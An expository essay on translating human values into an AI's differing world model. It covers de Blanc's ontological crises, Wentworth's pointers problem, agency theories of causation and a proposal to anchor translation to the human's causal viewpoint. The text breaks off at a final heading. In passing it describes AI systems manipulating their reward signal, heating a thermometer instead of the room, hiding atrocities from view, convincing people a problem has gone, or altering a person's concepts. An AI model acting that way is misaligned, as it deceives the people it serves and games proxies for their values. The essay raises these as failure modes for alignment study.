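# Translating human values into an AI's world model from the human's own causal viewpoint

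## Moving a person's values into a different model of the world

Utility translation is the task of converting a utility function defined on one model of the world into a utility function defined on another. A utility function gives each possible state of affairs a number, higher for better. A world model is an agent's representation of what exists, how it behaves and what actions would change. The agent's ontology is the set of things and variables from which it builds that model. Utility translation matters in designing artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI that serves people may come to model the world in terms they do not use. People care about warm rooms, healthy trees and happy neighbours, but the AI's model may have no variable for any of these, and an AI cannot pursue a goal in terms that its model lacks.

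One natural thing for a translation to preserve is causal structure, meaning the facts about what would change in response to what. Some philosophers hold that this structure depends in part on what an agent can do and know. If they are right, a person and an AI may have different causal structures, and whoever designs the translation would then have to choose whose to preserve.

### A map between two models

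*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal treatment of a single agent that replaces its own model. Suppose programmers give an agent with a classical model of physics the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly bounded objects and may not appear at all. The new model does not specify how good any state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

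One solution is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which remain defined however its model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the environment. The reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it. He instead looks for a way to translate the goal from the old model into the new one.

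Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. At every time step the agent performs an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces a sensor reading, also probabilistically. A table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and a single table A of sensor probabilities specify the whole model. O₀ denotes the old model and O₁ the new one.

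De Blanc seeks a stochastic map φ from the new model, O₁, back to the old one, O₀. It assigns to each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. If U is the utility function on O₀, then U∘φ (φ first, then U) is a utility function on O₁. The agent evaluates a new state by averaging the utilities of the old states that the new one might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities.

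Everything then hangs on the choice of φ. De Blanc's guiding idea is that one should be able to simulate either model with the other. Take a state of O₁, translate it into O₀, predict there what action x will do, and translate the result back with a second map, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The answer should come as close as possible to the prediction that O₁ gives directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and chooses the two maps that minimise the total:

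Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has one more map in each sensor term, which makes the tables impossible to multiply. The formula here follows his description in words.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between, and wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search, which improves a random guess in small steps, and found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends and the second and fourth new cells with the two old inner cells, and split the middle cell almost evenly between those two (0.503 to 0.496). The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere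 else, which agrees with intuition. If the agent had valued the second cell instead, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about one half, which is much less obviously right.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. A more important restriction for people and AI is that both models in his scheme share one set of actions and one set of sensor symbols. He treats these as "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment" and sets aside models that differ in them, leaving the replacement of sensors or motors to those who extend his work. The formula depends on this assumption, since its sums run over the actions x and each term compares what the same action does in the two models. But a person turns a knob or opens a window, while an AI might send commands to thousands of valves and read as many sensors.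 To compute the sums, someone would first have to decide which of the AI's actions count as which of the person's, and that decision is already part of the translation.

### Values about things that nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) moved the question from one agent with two models to a person and an AI that tries to help her. He represents the person as an ideal reasoner whose utility function takes its inputs from her own model. He notes that most of these inputs are latent variables, which she infers but never observes directly. For example, she infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes. Her preferences are about the actual state of these things, whatever she estimates it to be. If she hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, she wants this to be true even if she will never find out.

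Wentworth gives an example of an AI that misses this difference. The AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds, some of which have a genocide in an obscure country, and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world with a genocide low only if the pictures show mass graves, so the AI learns that she prefers worlds where mass killing stays out of the news. Studying her choices instead of her rankings would not solve the problem. Her choices depend on her estimates, and the AI cannot learn from them how much she values the happiness of people her choices never affect.

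A deeper problem is that a latent variable gets its meaning from the model it belongs to. Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but nothing in the world corresponds to that variable, so it is unclear what an AI should do for her. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that plans with her model inherits her mistakes about how the world behaves. If it plans with its own model, the quantities she values may be undefined there. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, a forum overview from August 2026, still lists the problem as open, under value learning.

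In a review beneath Wentworth's post, the reviewer compares the post with de Blanc's paper and asks how an AI can do better than a person if it starts from the same prior beliefs and she already acts almost optimally on them. The reviewer answers that the AI has different channels for acting and observing. On this account, the AI is useful because of a difference that de Blanc assumed away.

The mismatch can also involve something more ordinary than a ghost. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) uses the example of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition but many psychologists believe is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. An AI might understand all the links between these phenomena without having a variable for depression. In theory, it should be able to help more effectively than people who see only the single condition,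 but nothing in its model would correspond to the goal "less depression". It could fail by adopting the goal of convincing people that depression has gone.

Demski also doubts that translation is quite the right picture. When no good translation exists, he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. This is a problem for de Blanc's current procedure, because its search returns a map no matter how badly the two models fit, and de Blanc sets no level of mismatch at which the agent should stop and ask.

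How often human and AI models will differ this much is an empirical question, and there is some reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have already picked out the likely referents, and that current neural networks seem to represent many human concepts. They do not take this as a guarantee. Two agents can make identical predictions about everything they observe and still use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some latent variables do carry over between agents under additional conditions.

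### Seeing and doing

Two models might also have to agree about the effects of actions. The standard tool for describing these effects is the causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes how it would respond to changes in the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each equation represents a separate mechanism that can be disrupted while the rest go on working. An intervention, written do(X = x), disrupts the mechanism for X by setting X from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Formally, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged.

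Consider a person in a heated room. She sets a heater (H), the heater warms the room (W), and a thermometer shows a reading (R). She values the warmth. Her causal model has two equations:

W = aH + e

R = W

The constant a is the strength of the heater, and e is everything else that affects the warmth, such as the weather outside. Warmth is a latent variable for her, which she infers from the thermometer and the feeling on her skin. That feeling is also an instrument, though not a very reliable one.

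As long as she only watches, the reading and the warmth always agree, so a high reading is excellent evidence of a warm room. When she closes her hand around the thermometer, the reading climbs but the room stays as it was. P(W | R = high) differs from P(W), because she learns something about the room by seeing a high reading, whereas P(W | do(R = high)) equals P(W), because making the reading high does not change the room. Her hand has replaced the equation R = W, but the equation for W does not contain R and still holds. If she turns up the heater instead, both the warmth and the reading rise. The usual textbook example is a barometer, which predicts the weather without affecting it. In *Quantum Causal Models* (2019), the barometer sits in an airtight box that forces it to show a chosen pressure, and the question is what the chance of rain would then be.

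Suppose an AI learns her values from records of ordinary days, when nobody touched the thermometer. "She values the warmth" and "she values the reading" fit those records equally well. But a utility function on the reading would favour heating only the thermometer once that became easier than heating the room. Wentworth's distinction between a valued variable and an estimate of it can therefore be tested with an intervention that changes one without changing the other.

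Observation also can't determine which variables affect which. Substituting the first equation into the second gives R = aH + e. The pair W = aH + e and R = aH + e has the same solutions as the original pair, so no amount of observation could distinguish the two models. In the rewritten model, however, warmth has no effect on the reading; the heater and the weather affect each of them separately. If somebody fixed the warmth of the room directly, whatever the heater and the weather were doing, the reading would follow the warmth in the original model but would still follow the heater and the weather in the rewritten one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of this example. As *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains, two causal models can generate the same distribution of data, so predicting the effect of an intervention takes more information than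 that distribution contains.

Some ways of changing a variable do not qualify as interventions. Under James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, an intervention on X to test whether X causes Y must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, or depend on anything else that does. If the person warms the thermometer over a stove, the stove also heats the room. If she grips it only on days when the room is already warm, the reading and the warmth stay correlated, however freely she chose to do so. In neither case does she learn whether the reading causes the warmth. The conditions don't require a person to make the change, so a short circuit in the thermometer could meet them as well as a hand could.

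De Blanc's criterion compares the two models action by action, so it already covers acting as well as observing, but all the actions belong to one agent. A person and an AI can take different actions. The person can set the heater or grip the thermometer, but she can set the warmth only indirectly, through something like the heater or a window. An AI that runs the building might control the air, the walls and the humidity separately, or rewrite the number on the display. Under Woodward and Hitchcock's definition, this difference need not change what counts as an intervention. Other philosophers, including Peter Menzies and Huw Price, tie causation itself to what a free agent could bring about. If what counts as an intervention depends on the agent, we also have to decide whose interventions the translation should respect.

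## Philosophical arguments that causation depends on the agent's viewpoint

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Menzies and Price argued that our ordinary notions of cause and effect are essentially connected with our ability to intervene in the world. Roughly, their agency theory holds that A causes B if, from an agent's point of view, doing A would be a means of bringing about B. They compared causation to colour. On one standard account, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions, so the concept of red involves a human response. Menzies and Price thought the concept of a cause involves human action in much the same way.

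One objection is that the theory is circular, because bringing something about is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered that a child learns what it is to bring something about by doing it, just as she learns "red" from samples, and needs no causal concept beforehand. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) prefers to explain why creatures in our situation came to think in causal terms, rather than try to define causation. This explanation requires that our ancestors were agents, but not that they thought of themselves as agents. The change makes the theory easier to defend, but explaining how we acquired a concept does not by itself settle whether the world has a causal structure of its own.

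### Options and fixtures

In *Causal Perspectivalism*, first circulated in 2005, Price argues that causal concepts are perspectival, meaning that how they apply depends on the situation of whoever uses them. He describes this situation with a simple template of deliberation. An agent's options are the matters it takes itself to be deciding, and everything else is a fixture. Direct options are under the agent's immediate control, while indirect options are the ends it can achieve by choosing among the direct ones.

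For the person in the heated room, the heater setting is a direct option and the warmth an hour from now is an indirect one. The fixtures include things she knows, such as this morning's snow, and things she could find out before she chooses, such as the current thermometer reading. They also include tomorrow's weather, which she can't know before she chooses but doesn't think she can control.

Acting fixes something that was not already fixed, so an agent can't know what she will choose while the choice is still open to her. Suppose she is deciding whether to turn on the heater and claims to know that she will leave it off. If the choice is really open, she can make that claim false by turning the heater on, so she can't rely on it as knowledge. If she treats the claim as settled, she has stopped deliberating. Price's rule is that an agent's control over something overrides any claim to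 know it beforehand.

An onlooker can treat a person's choice as evidence about the past, but the person choosing cannot. Price, in *The practical arrow*, imagines a woman whose choice of a particular kind of doughnut is a sign that she grew up in Berlin. Someone watching her may hope that she picks it, because he would like her to be a native Berliner. But it would make no sense for her to pick it in order to have grown up there, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. Price finds the idea in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that any present volition of ours is irrelevant, for us, to any past event. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, bases an account of causation on this link between choice and evidence. On her view, one thing causes another when the two stand in the kind of evidential relation that a person relies on in choosing the first as a way to get the second.

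Price calls an agent's particular mix of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability its causal viewpoint. Two agents can have different causal viewpoints, and some beings might have none. The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that observe the world and talk to one another but cannot act. Price adds the example of angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who sit on the shoulders of Berliners and predict what they will do. An angel's presence may change what its Berliner does in ways the angel can't foresee, but the angel still has no options, however much it knows, because it decides nothing.

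Dummett thought that his trees could have a thin concept of cause, based on which events explain which, and that they would notice its direction in time. If he was right, some causal thinking does not require agency. Either way, unlike the trees, an AI that runs a building has options and therefore a causal viewpoint. The question is how far it differs from a person's.

### Reversed time and distant strangers

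In 1993 Menzies and Price thought that agents with small and large powers would recognise the same causal relations, because an agent with small powers can reason by analogy to cases beyond its reach. They expected only a being with no agency at all to differ.

Price later changed his mind because of a thought experiment about time. We remember the past and not the future, and physicists connect this with the thermodynamic gradient, the increase in entropy (roughly, disorder) towards the future. Price supposes that the gradient runs the other way in some other region of the universe. Creatures there would remember what we call the future, treat it as fixed, and deliberate about what we call the past. They would say that B causes A where we say that A causes B.

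Price argues that neither side would be wrong. He compares "cause" with "foreigner". People on the other side of a border mean the same by the word as we do, but they apply it to us. Foreigners are real, and we can discover facts about them, such as where they live. But being foreign is less objective than it seemed before we travelled.

Woodward gives a more familiar example, in which a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have lived if a stranger from a distant city had brought the drug, but nobody says that the stranger's absence caused the death, because we don't regard his visit as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that our interests and beliefs influence which possibilities we take seriously, and that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective. In Price's terms, we treat the behaviour of distant strangers as a fixture, but someone else might treat it as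 an option.

The two examples support different conclusions. The reversed creatures would disagree with us about the direction of causation, though nobody knows whether such creatures exist. People disagree every day about which possibilities are serious, but these disagreements are less fundamental. Two people who disagree about whether to blame the stranger can still agree that the patient would have lived if the stranger had come.

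### Woodward's objections

Woodward set out his main objections to the agency theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003). One concerns causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moving continental plates that cause earthquakes. Menzies and Price had replied that the plates share intrinsic, non-causal features with things we can manipulate, and that we extend our causal judgements to them by analogy. Woodward pointed out that a seismologist's small model may look like the real thing but leave out processes that matter only at full scale. The model resembles the plates in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the relevant resemblance is itself causal.

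Price answers that Woodward has the same problem. Woodward also believes there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so he too must say what would happen if somebody did. Perhaps he can rely on physical symmetries, such as the principle that a process works the same way in another place, but then so can an agency theorist. This reply is fair, but it does not supply the non-causal account of resemblance that the 1993 theory needed. It works best for Price's later version, which no longer tries to define causation.

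Price also describes a case in which such principles would not give an answer. A distant region connects with ours only through two wormholes. Someone sends two matched clocks into the region, one through each wormhole. On the far side the clocks run in opposite directions in time, and nothing settles which is right. What we could bring about in that region would depend on which wormhole we used. Price concludes that any extension of our causal concepts to places where we can't act is provisional. If Woodward insists that causation still runs in a definite direction there, he has to explain how anyone could know which direction it is.

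Another objection is that a free action is not always a proper intervention. Suppose an experimenter freely gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, and they recover because being treated raises their hopes. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery, but the experimenter's act caused the recovery by raising the patients' hopes, not through the drug. The drug would still count as a cause under a simple agency theory, whereas Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes acts that affect the outcome by another route.

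Price accepts this almost entirely, and thinks it fits the comparison with colour. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story about John, who works in a tie shop and learns to correct his colour judgements for unusual lighting. The correction doesn't make colour any less dependent on human vision. In the same way, we begin by trusting our own actions to reveal causes, and learn when not to. Woodward himself suggests that people treat their voluntary actions as interventions by default, and that this often works. When someone flips a switch in an unfamiliar house and a light comes on each time, her flips usually meet the conditions for an intervention. The placebo case shows that an agent's causal beliefs can be false even by the standards of its own viewpoint.

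Woodward's harshest charge is that the agency theory involves magical thinking. He argues that causal relations would hold even if we could not manipulate anything or did not exist. Denying this, he says, means supposing that our abilities or interests somehow create connections between events, which would take god-like powers. Price denies that the theory has this consequence. He argues that sunsets were red before anyone could see them, because we apply our actual standard of redness to the distant past, and that we do the same with causation. Which concept we use is the part that depends on us. Price says it would instead be god-like to suppose that our own viewpoint has priority over every other.

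Woodward also asks why evolution would have given us a habit of projecting causes onto a world that contains only correlations. Price replies that words like "here" and "now" also reflect the speaker's position, and that no creature that has to act in a particular place could do without them.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask what an agent's causal thinking covers. In a 2007 paper, Woodward distinguished three grades of agent. An egocentric agent grasps only that its own actions have regular effects, such as the room getting warmer when it turns up the heater. An agent with an "agent causal" viewpoint understands that the room also gets warmer when somebody else turns up the heater. An agent with a fully causal viewpoint understands that the relation holds even when no agent is involved, as when a short circuit switches the heater on.

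Price welcomes this account and thinks the agency theory needs something like it. He does not accept that every agent who reaches the fully causal grade must arrive at the same causal relations, since the time-reversed creatures could reach it too. But Woodward's grades show that a person's causal model can cover much more than she can control herself. If she has a fully causal viewpoint, she already has beliefs about what would happen if an AI set the heater.

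### Is the viewpoint part of the meaning?

Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, grants Price his time-reversed creatures and asks what they would prove. She separates three ways in which a concept can depend on its users:

- The concept may pick out something in the world whose description mentions no users, while facts about the users explain why they care about that thing and not another.
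- Claims that use the concept may be true or false only relative to a hidden parameter, which the context supplies.
- The concept may work like an indexical, such as "now", where a word in the sentence visibly takes its reference from the context.

Price's comparison with "foreigner" suggests that the truth of a causal claim varies with the speaker. Ismael thinks his argument supports only the claim that facts about us explain our interest in causation. She compares his reversed creatures with a well-known example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a different chemical, XYZ, fills a world's lakes and quenches thirst. Most people who consider the example say that XYZ is not water, whatever the inhabitants call it. We could likewise say that the reversed creatures use the word "cause" for something else. When Ismael informally asked students and friends who were not philosophers about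 such creatures, their answers were divided. She takes this as a sign that our ordinary use of "cause" does not settle the question. Anyone who can use the word "near" knows that what is near depends on where the speaker is, but people can use "cause" well without any idea that the direction of causation might depend on them.

Ismael would rather compare causation with simultaneity. Physicists discovered that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, and this was a discovery about the world, not about the word. In the causal case, she takes the frame to be a choice, described by Pearl, between exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values the model works out. The person in the heated room treats the heater as exogenous and computes the warmth from W = aH + e. But one can also solve the equation for the heater:

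H = (W − e)/a

If we treat the warmth as exogenous, we can ask how the heater's setting varies with it. The relation between the quantities is the same, but the direction of influence is reversed. We prefer to make earlier variables exogenous because we need to know what our actions will lead to.

On Ismael's view, all viewpoints share the same pattern of how quantities vary together under different assumptions about what is held fixed. If she is right, the agency theory does not rule out an observer-independent target for a translation, though such a target might be hard to use. Ismael admits that nobody can yet recover causal models from fundamental physics just by choosing a direction in time, and that the literature has no clear, shared account of the underlying structure. She also says that some concepts, including the value of a dollar, the beauty of a rainbow, cruelty and romantic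 love, have very little content left once we remove the human form of life around them. Many things people care about are like these, so a structure common to all viewpoints could leave out much of what a utility function is about.

### Causal agents as physical systems

The time-reversed creatures would matter a great deal if a designer could build one in our world, but Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, gives a physical reason to think that this is impossible. She starts from laws of motion that work equally well in both directions of time and adds the hypothesis that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Given this, the present large-scale state of the world contains records of its past, such as footprints and scars. The records and the low-entropy beginning together fix every past event that has left a large-scale trace, so a local change made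 now does not alter the probabilities of those events. No matching condition holds at the other end of time, so the change can affect the future. This asymmetry holds whether or not there are any agents.

The asymmetry does, however, depend on describing the world in large-scale terms such as temperature and pressure. Such descriptions group many microscopic states into one larger state, which physicists call coarse-graining. Ismael notes that if we allowed any grouping, however contrived, we could find one under which the asymmetry ran backwards. The useful question for her is whether a physical agent could sense and act on the world through such a grouping.

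In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) model a causal agent as a very simple machine. It has an energy source, sensors that the world does work on, actuators that do work on the world, and a learning component that models the correlations between what the machine did and what it then sensed. All of these parts give off heat as they operate, so the machine can run only in the direction in which entropy increases. Evans and colleagues conclude that its deliberation must run in that direction too.

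*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes a machine that fires particles at a small energy barrier. Low-energy particles bounce back, while high-energy ones pass over the barrier and never return. The machine receives a reward for each particle that comes back. At first it fires both kinds equally often, and then it learns to fire mostly low-energy ones. It has learned something about the barrier using only its records of what it did and sensed. The paper also shows that reversing time in the equations for the machine's sensors and actuators turns each into the other, so the machine can't keep the same parts and deliberate in the opposite direction of time.

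Ismael accepts this result and also explains why such agents exist. She compares them with the turbine in a dam, which turns with the current because people build turbines to exploit the current. Similarly, creatures that gather and use information exist because there is a thermodynamic gradient for them to exploit.

These are theoretical arguments about a minimal agent, and Milburn and Shrapnel assume that machines with all the features they list exist or can be built. But the features are modest, and an AI with sensors, actuators and a power supply would have them. Evans and colleagues argue that all agents with the same constraints will agree about what causes what. This gives causal claims a kind of objectivity even if they depend on a viewpoint. It also answers the objection that the agency theory is specifically about humans.

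Evans and colleagues say that an agent's causal viewpoint depends on its physical capabilities as well as its direction in time. These capabilities determine which variables the agent picks out to manipulate and strongly influence where it draws the line between the system it studies and that system's environment, and a machine may differ from us in all these respects.

### Where a person and an AI could differ

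A person and an AI on the same planet share the same arrow of time. If Evans and colleagues are right, both will treat the past as fixed and look for effects in the future. Their argument that causation is relative to the agent therefore gives little reason to expect the person's and the AI's causal models to conflict.

An AI and humans will differ in what they can control. An AI that runs a hospital's deliveries might see bringing antibiotics from a distant city as an obvious option, and might say that the failure to send them caused a patient's death. The patient's family might never have thought of it, but they can understand what the AI means and agree that the delivery would have saved him. When people can reason about interventions they couldn't make themselves, a difference in control mainly changes which causes seem worth mentioning.

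The AI and the human will also differ in what they can know before acting. Suppose the AI can predict from a person's habits that she will turn up the heater at six. In Price's template, the AI can treat her action as a fixture and plan around it, but she can't while she is still deciding, because for her it is an option. The same event then has a different place in their two causal viewpoints, although both remember the same past.

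The choice of variables leaves the most room for conflict. As Evans and colleagues report, Woodward holds that whether and how variables are causally related is an objective matter, but only once we have chosen the variables and the level of detail. A person and an AI may choose differently. Ismael explains that evolved creatures rely on large-scale variables because microscopic information rarely improves their predictions in ordinary surroundings, where too many outside influences interfere. She adds that people can often shut out those influences in a laboratory. An AI with good instruments might therefore find uses for much finer variables than ours.

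Differences in control matter here too, because an agent that can change two things separately has a reason to represent them separately. The person in the heated room has a single variable for warmth. If the AI controls the air temperature, wall temperature and humidity separately, many combinations of settings would feel equally warm to her, but some might dry out her throat or make the walls damp. The effects of warmth are therefore not well defined in the AI's model until someone specifies which combinations count as making the room warm.

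## The proposal to translate values from the human's own causal viewpoint

Even if causal structure depends partly on what an agent can do and know, a designer can choose which agent's position matters. The designer could choose the human's, so that the AI preserves the causal structure a person sees from her own position, whatever structure it uses itself. We can call this choice anchoring. In the heated room, the AI would look for something in its own model that responds to the heater and affects the thermometer as warmth does from her position.

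No author seems to have set out the full case for anchoring. The argument below is a reconstruction from Price's agency theory, Wentworth's account of values in *The Pointers Problem*, and Demski's 2018 forum post *Policy Alignment*.

1. Causal structure depends in part on the causal viewpoint of the agent who describes it.
2. A person's values concern variables in her own world model, and the causal structure of that model is part of what gives those variables their meaning.
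3. A translation of her values should preserve whatever gives those variables their meaning.
4. An AI can identify her causal viewpoint and work out the causal structure seen from it, even if its own viewpoint is different.

Conclusion: the AI should translate her values in a way that preserves the causal structure seen from her causal viewpoint.

### The closest precursor

*Policy Alignment* comes nearest to this conclusion. Demski imagines a robot that helps a perfectly rational human. The robot has some evidence e and must choose an action. He proposes that it should choose the action a with the highest value of

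Σₛ P(s | the robot takes a after seeing e) U(s)

Here s ranges over complete states of the world, and P and U are the human's probabilities and utilities. Demski adds that the robot should use a causal version of the formula if the human thinks causally. In intervention notation, the condition would become do(the robot takes a).

The more common approach, value learning, combines the human's utilities with the AI's probabilities. Demski describes a plan that the AI expects to turn out well and the humans expect to turn out badly, with no time to test who is right. A value-learning AI would carry out the plan, but an AI that follows his formula would not, because the humans would not want it to. He concedes that a value-learning AI might avoid such situations, because it would know that people want a say in big decisions.

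Another reason for his proposal is that nobody can fully separate a person's probabilities from her utilities by studying her choices. For example, someone may ignore all evidence that love isn't real because she thinks a world without love is very unlikely, or because she doesn't care what happens in such a world, and her choices would be the same either way.

A commenter objected that an AI which knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket for the human, even if she would disapprove. Demski answered that if she thinks the AI is reliable about lotteries, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and if she doesn't, she has no reason to want it to buy them.

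Anchoring is less demanding than Demski's proposal because it preserves only the structure of the human's model and lets the AI improve the numbers. In the equation W = aH + e, the AI may have measured the heater's strength, a, far better than the human has, and it should use its own figure. It would still keep warmth as a variable that the heater affects and the thermometer reading does not. A defender of anchoring can therefore agree with the commenter about the lottery ticket. However, anchoring does not protect against an AI that is confident and wrong about the numbers, whereas Demski's formula does.

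### Two premises about causes and values

DeWitt argues that Price's case for the claim that causal structure depends on a viewpoint rests on an unacceptable premise, and defends a view called pragmatist realism. On this view, we identify causes through human concerns and practices, but the causal relation itself does not depend on any agent's perspective.

If DeWitt is right, anchoring becomes easier and less necessary. Where the person's model and the AI's model are both accurate, they would be two selections from the same causal facts, so they could not contradict each other. The AI would still have to know which selection the person had made, because the person's values concern the variables in it. The argument can therefore still work with a weaker first premise, that only the choice of variables and serious possibilities depends on the viewpoint.

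The premise about values doesn't specify how an AI can tell which of a person's causal beliefs to preserve and which to correct. Ismael says that she used to think of aspirin as pills that cure headaches and now has a concept based on its chemical composition. Her early causal belief helped her to pick out aspirin, but she could later revise it and still be thinking about the same drug. Similarly, the person in the heated room might believe that her heater works by drying the air. If she is wrong, an AI that preserved this belief would serve her badly. It should preserve the causal relations that she relies on to identify warmth, but correct her other mistakes.

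The premise about translation is hard to deny, because a translation that changed the meaning of the human's variables would not be a translation of her values. But it doesn't help with translating a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model, such as the ghosts in Wentworth's example.

### Stepping to someone's left

Suppose a woman asks a man facing her to step to "my left". He sees which way she is facing, works out the direction she means, and moves to his own right. He can do this without deciding whose left is the real one or changing how he uses the word himself. Price compares cause and effect to perspectival categories such as left and right.

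The causal structure seen from a person's position can differ from what she believes about it, so an anchored translation can correct her theory about the heater. Similarly, the speaker's left depends on which way she is facing, even if she is too dizzy to know.

Price's template complicates this, because it defines an agent's options as the matters the agent takes itself to be deciding. Suppose an office thermostat isn't connected to anything, and a worker who doesn't know this adjusts it whenever he is cold. The temperature counts as one of his options under Price's definition, even though he can't control it. An AI that wants to help him should keep his idea of warmth but drop his belief that the thermostat controls it. To do that, the AI needs to know both what he can do and what he thinks he can do.

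The parallel with "left" is also weaker because the listener already knows everywhere he could step and only needs the speaker's orientation to choose, while an AI may not have the person's variables at all. There is also a simple rule for converting one person's left into another's, but nobody has a comparable rule for causal viewpoints.

### Applying actual standards

The argument for anchoring uses Price's reply that we apply our actual standards of redness or causation even to a world without people. We also apply them to a world where our eyes had evolved differently, so sunsets there would still be red.

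Anchoring does the same for places where only the AI acts. Suppose the person wants her greenhouse to stay warm while she spends a year abroad. Nobody will be there to turn a knob, and the AI will work through valves she has never seen. Her actual concept of warmth still determines whether the greenhouse counts as warm.

It matters that the standard is the actual one. As Ismael notes, Price's definition of an effect leaves open whether a creature's causes are whatever relations guide its own deliberation or only those that guide ours. This choice would matter in a translation because if "warm" meant whatever the person's concept picked out at the time, the AI could satisfy her values by changing her concept, much as one could make every sunset "red" by altering everyone's eyes. Fixing the standard beforehand prevents this, but it also preserves any mistakes in the standard.

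A standard sometimes doesn't settle a new case. Price's example is whether it is now night at some spot on a distant planet. Since simultaneity depends on a frame of reference, the question has no answer until somebody chooses a frame. Price concludes that we can extend a concept tied to our situation only as far as we can map the relevant part of that situation onto the new case. The person's concept of warmth applies easily when an AI opens a window, since she opens windows herself, but it may not settle whether a room is warm if no room has ever had its combination of air temperature, wall temperature and humidity.

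The comparison with colour also doesn't explain why the AI should use the person's standards. It shows that people can consistently apply their own standards everywhere, but an AI could do the same with its own, just as, on Price's account, people on both sides of a border are right to call each other foreigners. The AI should use the person's standards because the values are hers and its task is to serve them, just as the listener steps to the speaker's left because the speaker made the request. This reason comes from the purpose of the translation, and no theory of causation could provide it.

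### Is the target still objective?

A target can depend on a person without being subjective. For example, any observer could record that she can set the heater but not tomorrow's weather. An anchored target is not observer-independent, because an agent in a different position could have a different structure, but observers can still agree on her structure, just as they can agree on which side is her left.

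Ismael has a similar requirement for frames of reference. A frame can be anything we need to specify to recover a concept from more basic facts, as long as we can describe the frame itself in terms that are the same in every frame. She also notes that the beliefs that a meeting starts at noon and that it starts now can describe the same fact but play different roles in a person's thinking. An AI can record that the person's meeting starts at noon without having to go to it, and it can likewise record what the person is able to decide without having to make the decision.

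Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give a reason to think that recording what a person controls is harder than it looks. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that an observer must make some independent choice before judging whether a system meets any of these conditions.

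Abel and colleagues discuss boundaries using an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what she is doing with it, we might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. To decide whether a system is the source of its own actions, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer depends on the variables in it. This point comes from Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models. They claim that in some cases one reasonable choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not.

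Both points apply to a person with an AI. Suppose she can ask the AI to change the humidity and the wall temperature separately. If we draw the boundary around her and the AI together, her causal viewpoint is close to the AI's, because she controls the two quantities independently. If we draw it around her body, she controls a knob and some windows. Anchoring would then give different targets for the same person, depending on where we draw the boundary.

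*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes that information processing comes in three ordered classes and that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest class. Even if this is right, an AI could know that someone is an agent without knowing which things she controls.

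The objection also confuses relative with subjective. What the person can control depends on the boundary and the variables, but once those are stated, it is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical and they don't formally define a frame. They also suggest that some frames might be better than others for prediction or explanation. A designer has a further reason to put the AI outside the boundary, which is to find out what the person values before the AI acts for her. Her glasses and her car can stay inside. The boundary will be harder to choose for someone who has relied on an AI for years and thinks of its abilities as her own.

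### Describing one viewpoint from another

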